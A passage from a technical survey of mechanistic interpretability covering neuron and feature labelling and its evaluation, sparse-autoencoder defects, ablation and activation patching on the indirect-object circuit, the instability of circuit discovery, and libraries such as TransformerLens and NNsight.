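Older factorisation methods can also produce the dictionary. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps its directions at right angles, so it can't find more features than there are dimensions. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds each activation only by adding parts. It needs non-negative inputs, so it can't be used on the residual stream, although a variant called semi-NMF accepts negative inputs. K-means assigns each activation to a single cluster, so it can't represent "Dallas" as both a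 city and something Texan. These methods take little compute and are often good enough for a small classifier. But if superposition is real, a language model has more features than dimensions, and only an overcomplete dictionary can include them all.

### Automatic labelling

A dictionary can contain millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They showed GPT-4 the texts on which a neuron was most active, with the activation at each token, and asked for a short description. The same procedure works for features, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the many versions that followed.

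A plausible description can be wrong, so it needs testing on text the labeller hasn't seen. The two common tests are simulation and detection. In simulation, a language model reads only the description and a new text, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, a judge gets the description and a set of passages and decides which ones activate the unit. Detection takes less compute because the judge makes only one decision per passage, but it doesn't measure where in the passage the unit is active or how strongly.

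One description often can't cover a polysemantic unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that activate a unit into clusters and labels each cluster separately. It split one neuron's texts into a cluster about causation and another about prepositions. Labelling the clusters separately gave better activation scores than writing one label for all the texts.

Some of the best recent scores are for descriptions of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and write descriptions of the neurons. A judge using these descriptions could tell activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing them. The descriptions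 could also be used to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

The 95% is easier to reach than it seems, because the comparison is with random text. If a neuron is active on "Thursday" and no other day, the label "days of the week" is too broad, but it will still separate the neuron's passages from random ones almost perfectly.

### The test of Huang and colleagues

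*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that this kind of leniency can be badly misleading. GPT-4 had labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,700 of the labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the level at which Bills and others considered most of a neuron's strongest behaviour explained. Huang and colleagues audited a sample of 300 of these high-scoring labels.

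Their first test treats a label as a claim that the neuron is active on all strings that fit the label and on no others. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

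On average, 64% of the strings that fit a label activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fit the label (recall). The combined F1 score was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels contained some information. But the correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so among these top-rated labels, a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label.

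The original scoring used only ten texts per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, and only a text containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that one of the five random texts does is

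$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one text in 10,000 is like this, the chance is about 0.05%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoid this by sampling test strings from the label itself, so about half of them are "2001".

The second test changes the neurons' activations and checks the effect on the model's output. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues ran tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of the labels. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where the labels did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens worked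 far better than either, so the model did have neurons that affected its answers, but they could not be found reliably from the labels. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

Vague wording was part of the problem. More than 30% of the labels contained "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella. For this reason, Huang and colleagues would prefer labels written in a formal language, such as a programming language. Their results concern an old model and an early labelling method, and better labels now exist, but any test that draws its negative examples at random still has the same scoring flaw.

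### Known defects of sparse autoencoders

Labels can also fail because the features themselves are poor. Some features are dead, meaning they never activate on any text in a large sample, so the computation spent on them is wasted. When Templeton and others trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, about 2% of features were dead in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. The problem is largely fixable. Gao and others at OpenAI got the share down to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and by training dead features on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct.

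Reconstructing activations from features is a harder problem. When Gao and others replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The part of the activations that the features miss may matter, and it has no labels. Researchers who trace computation through features have to include it as an error term.

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. In 2023 Anthropic researchers found that a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, one mainly for digits, another for letters and a third for base64 that encoded ordinary text. All three make sense, but the number of features per concept depends on the size of the dictionary, so a count of a model's "concepts" means little unless the dictionary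 size is also given.

Absorption is worse because it makes labels false in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US states and another for Texas. Any text about Texas should activate both. But training rewards sparsity, and the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the state direction to the Texas feature and leaving the state feature off. The state feature then activates for the other 49 states but not for Texas. Chanin and others found cases like this in 2024, including a feature for words that start with "s" that was not active on "short". A detector based on such a feature would miss examples for no visible reason. The top-activating texts don't reveal these gaps, since they show only where a feature is active.

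Two autoencoders trained on the same activations also learn different features. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, just 30% of the features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features for a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B. The remaining features may still be useful descriptions, but it is hard to argue that they are the units the model uses.

Heap and others reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on untrained, randomly initialised transformers produced features whose labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. The likely reason, as with probes on random networks, is that random layers preserve the identity of each word. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to label, whether or not the network uses it. A high labelling score is therefore not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

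*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares findings of this kind to a brain scan from 2009. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with stated uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. For a dictionary, a minimum test would be to train a second one on a randomised copy of the model and a third with another seed.

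SAEBench, a benchmark suite, measures several of these defects, and whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks is a separate question.

### Neurons or learned features?

Evidence from 2023 suggested that a model's own neurons are hard to interpret, which is why researchers break activations down into features. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published that year in Anthropic's interpretability journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, studied a small one-layer model. A human rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while learned features scored much higher. The OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable by its most generous measure.

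Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, now argue that this conclusion is wrong for modern models. A neuron in a current model can take positive or negative values, and each sign is called a pole. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. According to Cammarata, many neurons that look polysemantic have grown from one job into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate comes from a preliminary audit and depends on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

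In November, besides the labelling results above, Tigges and colleagues reported that the model relies mostly on its strongest activations. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the experts chosen by the router and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in, and found that most neurons had either a single group or one dominant group.

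Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support using neurons as features by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a prompt about a password cracker and on one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, although it would look polysemantic from its activations alone. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a companion post, they used neurons to detect harmful text, usually less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

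Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on a task where Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They kept a small set of units, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and removing those neurons eliminated almost all of it. Features did no better than an equal number of neurons.

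Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neurons partly to what earlier comparisons measured. Those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Switching to the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap. On questions like the Dallas one, they also found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and could steer the answer by changing them. However, a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret, and the verb task used only four sentence templates.

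The claim that neurons are sparse has met the most resistance. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues tested one model and left its shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. The group then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for the four families of ordinary, dense models:

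| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, so both sides have a trend that supports them. The absolute number matters more to anyone who wants to read a whole computation, because nobody can read 286,000 labels per token. The objection does not affect the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another forum reply, notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the Goodfire results hold for those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

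Learned features can also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They regarded its neurons as too polysemantic to interpret, so they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on about 1.6 billion activations. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. Many of the features were easy to interpret, such as one for Chinese text that promoted the first bytes of Chinese characters, but several others were polysemantic.

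Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but left roughly 100 million connections for a model far smaller than GPT-2. Turner and colleagues suspect that there is a better set of units than either neurons or their current features.

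For labelling what a unit does when it is strongly active, recent evidence supports trying neurons first. They need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and don't depend on the random seed used to train a second model. The case for learned features is strongest where a concept is spread over many neurons or appears only in weak activations, which is where the neuron studies are least informative. A fair comparison would apply the two tests of Huang and colleagues to both kinds of unit from the same model, using test strings that nearly fit each label instead of random text.

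## How can one show that an internal part causes a behaviour?

Showing that a model's output depends on a neuron or feature takes an intervention, because even a good label doesn't establish this. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

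Measuring the effect of a change requires a score for how strongly the model prefers the right name. The usual choice is the logit difference:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = \log \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The logit difference can show that the model's preference has weakened even when its top answer stays the same. But it depends only on the two names, so it would not change if an edit made both less likely by the same factor.

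### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Suppose we want to know whether head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) matters at the last token, "to". We run the model up to that head, replace the head's output with something else, let the remaining layers run, and compare the logit difference with the original. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant, so this can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
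- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts. It keeps whatever is constant across those texts and removes what varies.
- Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another text, usually chosen at random. The replacement is a vector that the head really produces, but it may carry misleading information from the other text.

The choice of reference texts matters too. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still show that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They averaged each sentence template separately to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

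### Activation patching and path patching

In activation patching, the researcher chooses a second prompt that differs from the first in a known way:

1. Run the original prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run the second prompt, here the one about Alice, Bob and Carol, and save the output of head 9.9 at "to".
3. Run the original prompt again, but insert the saved output in place of the head's own. Let all later layers recompute.
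4. Compare the two logit differences.

If the logit difference falls sharply, head 9.9 carries information about the names that affects the answer. This effect could reach the output directly or through other heads, and path patching separates these routes. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds every other head at its original value, so the change can reach the output only through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. To measure the effect on a later head's query, the researcher records the changed query, inserts it into a fresh run, and lets everything after it recompute.

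Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output in this way. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. These heads were named name movers because they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, turn the name movers' attention away from "John". They rely on even earlier heads that detect that "John" is repeated. Two more heads, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. The whole circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, 87% of the logit difference remained.

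Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the clauses raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23%, whereas adding a sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the explanation, although they admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

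### Ablating the name movers in the 2026 reproduction

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated parts of the study with Murano, their software framework for such experiments. When they patched each head at the last token, the same three name movers ranked highest and the same two negative name movers ranked lowest. They only partly reproduced another result. Disrupting the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries lowered the logit difference for heads 9.9 and 10.0, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the original and corrupted prompts, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6.

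They then mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference moved from 3.484 to 3.520, a rise of about 1%.

So the three heads are not necessary for the answer, at least on these prompts and with this replacement, but they may still help produce it when the model runs normally. After an ordinary ablation, later heads recompute and can make up for what is missing. The patching experiment prevented this by holding all the other heads at their original values.

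As a made-up example, suppose the name movers contribute +3.0 to the logit difference, the negative name movers −1.5 and everything else +2.0, for a total of 3.5. If we remove the name movers, the negative name movers might weaken to −0.3 and everything else might rise to +3.8. The total would still be 3.5, even though the name movers were the largest contributor in the original run.

Wang and colleagues had already seen a similar effect when they knocked out all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found eight heads, which they called backup name movers, that now had a strong direct effect on the output. The feed-forward blocks were redundant too. Knocking out any one block after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the blocks after the first were knocked out together.

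Researchers can look for backups missing from a circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checking whether performance drops equally in both. Wang and colleagues' circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But the circuit was incomplete, because a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

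### Do backup parts switch on?

Compensation also occurs in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that when many of the heads in the later layers were disabled, parts further on compensated imperfectly.

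These studies removed a part entirely, so they couldn't tell whether the backups switch on after the loss or had been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, instead weakened parts gradually in four open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as the models classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Many later units counteracted those neurons even in the undamaged model. As the main neurons' signal weakened, this opposition shrank roughly linearly, with no threshold at which backups switched on. Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those counteracted the main neurons in this way.

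In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. A backup head may therefore be a counterweight all along, with less to counteract after the ablation. The evidence for this is good on these two tasks. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so counterweights may be less common among other units.

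### The replacement value and the paired prompt

The same work explains why zero, mean and resampling ablation can disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on a true statement and $a(x')$ on a matching false one. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value $v$ on a scale they call the dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

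A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the false statement. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, zero ablation gives a dose of −4. This pushes the neuron four times as far past neutral as a full swap would, instead of removing the signal. If the average over the dataset is 4.4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.4 and leaves 40% of the signal in place. On another pair, with activations of 5 and 4.8, the same average gives a dose of −5. A single ablation experiment can thus apply a different intervention to every prompt, and the average effect mixes them together.

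The choice of the second prompt matters just as much, because patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues showed this on the heads that detect the repeated name, which pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When they patched in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. That result alone would suggest that the name-detecting heads hardly matter. When the second sentences changed the position information instead, the effect was at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

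### Adding a truth direction

An intervention can also add information. Marks and Tegmark (2024) looked for a direction in the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B that separates true statements from false ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced one of their experiments. They took the average layer-14 activation for true statements about cities, including negated ones, and subtracted the average for false ones. They then added this vector at two positions around the final full stop, in layers 8 to 14, while the model judged false statements about Spanish–English translations.

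Let $d$ be the average of $p(\text{TRUE}) - p(\text{FALSE})$. The normalised effect is the share of the gap between false and true statements that the edit covers:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{false, edited}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}$$

For example, if $d$ is −0.6 for false statements and +0.4 for true ones, an edit that raises $d$ to +0.28 for the false ones has an effect of 0.88. The effect in the reproduction was 0.88, compared with 0.85 in the original. Subtracting the vector from true statements had an effect of 0.98 in the reproduction and 0.97 in the original. The accuracies of probes trained on the same activations matched less well, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

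These results show that the direction is enough to change the model's answer, even on a topic that wasn't used to find it. They don't show that the model normally relies on this direction, because a large enough addition can force an output by itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, added a sparse autoencoder feature for California to a Gemma model. At the highest strength, the outputs for all four unrelated prompts became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

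### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which linguistic properties BERT relies on by removing them from its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions it used. For a probe with a single direction $w$ of length one, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w = (I - ww^\top)\,h$$

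If $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 2, so $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of $h'$ with $w$ is zero, which leaves the probe nothing to read. For a probe with several directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, the projection is

$$P = I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{+} W, \qquad WPh = 0$$

where $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained another one on the edited activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

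They then measured how often BERT's last layer still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
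| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The control is essential for grammatical relations because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys nearly everything. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, the 28-point gap between the last two columns is much better evidence that the model uses part of speech, though the removal may have taken out something that merely correlates with it. Probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model uses a property, since probes found phrase boundaries easily but removing that information did no harm.

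BERT may still use phrase boundaries. The projection removes only what a linear probe can find, so the same information may survive in a nonlinear form. The model may also have used it in an earlier layer. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing this information hurt its predictions most in the middle layers, around layers 5 to 7.

Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible in the input, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. An unchanged output therefore shows only that the model did not need the removed directions at that layer.

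### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose edges connect heads and feed-forward blocks, score every edge and keep the most important ones. ACDC, from 2023, intervenes on the parts one at a time, which is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and exact scores need two runs per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching edge $e$ from a gradient:

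$$\text{score}(e) \approx \big(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $M$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and $a_e$ is the activation passing along the edge. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together. A refinement, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients instead of a single gradient.

The circuits vary a good deal between runs. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 200 edges each, with 100 in common, have an overlap of 0.33. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. When they resampled the prompts from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling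 a circuit stable. Even exact edge scores differed considerably from one prompt to the next, so some of the variation is real, but the gradient estimate added more.

Unstable edges don't always matter in practice. In Gemma-2-2B, *CircuitSteer* (2026) found overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 between circuits from two data samples, but the steering vectors built from those circuits were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

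Changing the analyst's settings has a larger effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The type of ablation and the choice of corrupted prompts together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size.

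The 4% is partly due to those differences in size, since a circuit of 10 edges can't overlap by more than 1% with one of 1,000. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether the early, middle or late layers were most important. For random circuits the figure was 38%, so the method's results aren't just chance, but they are too unreliable to support a claim based on a single run.

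Circuits can also differ between prompts for the same task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. Head 9.9 was a name mover in both groups, but it received different signals. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked that name as the second item in a pair. When it came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits fell into groups by wording instead.

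Wu, Tonin and Cevher found the same dependence on wording in other tasks (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026). For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing prompts. The two results may be compatible, because averaging scores over many prompts can hide differences between individual prompts.

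*Query Circuits* (2025) describes an indirect-object prompt for which EAP-IG failed to find a circuit that reproduced the model's answer, although circuits found on paraphrases of the prompt did reproduce that answer. An intervention based on one prompt's circuit can also backfire on another prompt. Wu and colleagues tried to make a model favour plural verbs in one sentence by patching a circuit they had found on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

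## Which software libraries exist, and what does each of them do?

Most researchers run these experiments with open-source Python libraries that save activations, edit them and score the results. Most of these libraries are designed for models that run in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks, and that come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains the Transformers library for running them. Most also require the model's weights, so they work on Llama and Qwen but not on Claude or GPT-6.

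### Scoring the input

SHAP, Captum, Ferret and Inseq each take a model and a text and return attribution scores.

SHAP is the software that accompanied Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. It accepts any function that turns inputs into numbers, so the model can be a decision tree, a language model or a remote service. For text, it returns an estimated Shapley value for each token or group of tokens.

Captum, from Meta, implements many methods for interpreting PyTorch models, including integrated gradients. Users of its gradient methods have to add up the scores within each token's embedding themselves.

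Ferret runs several attribution methods on the same Hugging Face classifier and compares their faithfulness. Inseq handles models that generate text, including translation models, and returns a matrix of attribution scores between each output token and the tokens before it.

### Browsing and visualisation

Another group of tools displays what a model does with individual examples. AllenNLP Interpret (2019) works on models built with the AllenNLP library. It highlights the tokens with the largest gradients and searches for small edits to the text that change the prediction, or for words that can be deleted without changing the prediction. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT, 2020) shows a model's results on a dataset in a browser page, where the user can sort examples by error, edit a sentence to see how the prediction changes, and view attribution scores. LIT works with any framework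 if the user writes a short wrapper that describes the model's inputs and outputs.

BertViz (2019) draws attention weights and supports many Hugging Face transformers. Ecco (2021) runs in a notebook and shows how the ranking of a GPT-style model's candidate words changes from layer to layer. It can also group neurons that are active on the same tokens. The LM Transparency Tool (2024) traces the most important connections behind one predicted token back through the layers, down to individual heads and neurons.

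These tools are good for forming a hypothesis about one sentence. Testing it on thousands of sentences usually requires a script that uses one of the libraries for probing or for accessing a model's internals.

### Probing and ranking neurons

diagNNose (2020) extracts activations from recurrent networks and transformers, trains probes on them and runs tests of grammatical knowledge. NeuroX, which dates from 2019, takes Hugging Face models and texts with a label for each word. It returns probe accuracies and rankings of neurons, and it includes several of the ranking methods that Fan and colleagues compared. Many researchers now use neither and simply save the activations and fit a probe with scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library.

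### Three ways to reach a model's internals

Most PyTorch libraries for accessing a model's internals rely on hooks. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, such as layers, attention blocks and single matrices. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls when the computation reaches a given module, and it can read or replace the module's input or output. Plain hooks are enough for most patching experiments, but the user has to find the right module in every model, write a function for each one, and remove the hooks afterwards so they don't affect later runs.

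TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, originally solved this by rebuilding every architecture in one common form with named hook points. A hook point, as TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains, is a module that returns its input unchanged and exists only so that users can attach functions to it by name. This pseudocode sets head 3 in layer 5 to zero and saves the layer's output (layers and heads count from zero):

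```
saved = {}

def zero_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0        # text, position, head, dimension
    return z

def keep(stream, hook):
    saved["layer 5"] = stream

logits = model.run_with_hooks(text, fwd_hooks=[
    ("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", zero_head),
    ("blocks.5.hook_resid_post", keep)])
```

The library removes the hooks after the run, and the same code works on every supported model that has a head 3 in layer 5. But new models took effort to support, and support for them fell behind. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each architecture needed its own implementation inside the library, and that any difference from the original model could introduce bugs.

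Version 3.0, released in April 2026, therefore keeps the Hugging Face model instead of rebuilding it. An adapter maps the model's modules onto a few standard parts (embedding, attention, feed-forward block, normalisation and layer) and places hook points on them. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, whereas 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with the original model's. Unlike the old loader, the new one could not yet spread a model over several GPUs at release.

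NNsight has wrapped the original model from the start. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, treat the model as a graph of values $V$ and operations $A$, and the experiment as a second graph with its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two kinds of edges connect them:

$$\text{getters} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A getter passes a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter passes a value back. The combined graph of the model and experiment can't contain a loop. An experiment can use a value from layer 5 to change layer 10, but not to change layer 3 in the same run, because layer 5 depends on layer 3.

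The user writes ordinary Python inside a block, and NNsight runs it together with the model. For GPT-2 small, the same task looks like this:

```
with model.trace(text):
    model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 192:256] = 0
    layer_5 = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

This is shorter, but it doesn't mention head 3. The user has to know that GPT-2 places the outputs of its heads side by side before the matrix `c_proj`, with 64 numbers per head, so head 3 occupies numbers 192 to 255. Llama 3.1 8B calls the equivalent matrix `o_proj` and uses 128 numbers per head. Someone who changed the name but not the range would zero half of head 1 and get no error.

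NNsight originally recorded the experiment as a graph and ran it when the block ended. A recorded graph can be saved, checked for mismatched array sizes and sent to another machine, which is how NDIF, a service that runs large models remotely, received experiments. According to NNsight's documentation, newer versions instead extract the code in the block and run it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. The code therefore has to request values in the order the model computes them.

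NNsight works on any PyTorch network, but it keeps each model's own module names. Dumas points out in *nnterp* that GPT-2 stores its layers under `transformer.h` and LLaMA stores them under `model.layers`, so code written for one model usually breaks on another. nnterp is built on NNsight and renames the main parts of each supported transformer to `layers`, `self_attn`, `mlp`, `ln_final` and `lm_head`. It checks the renaming when it loads a model, and it includes a logit lens, Patchscopes and steering. Standard access to queries, keys and values is planned but not yet available.

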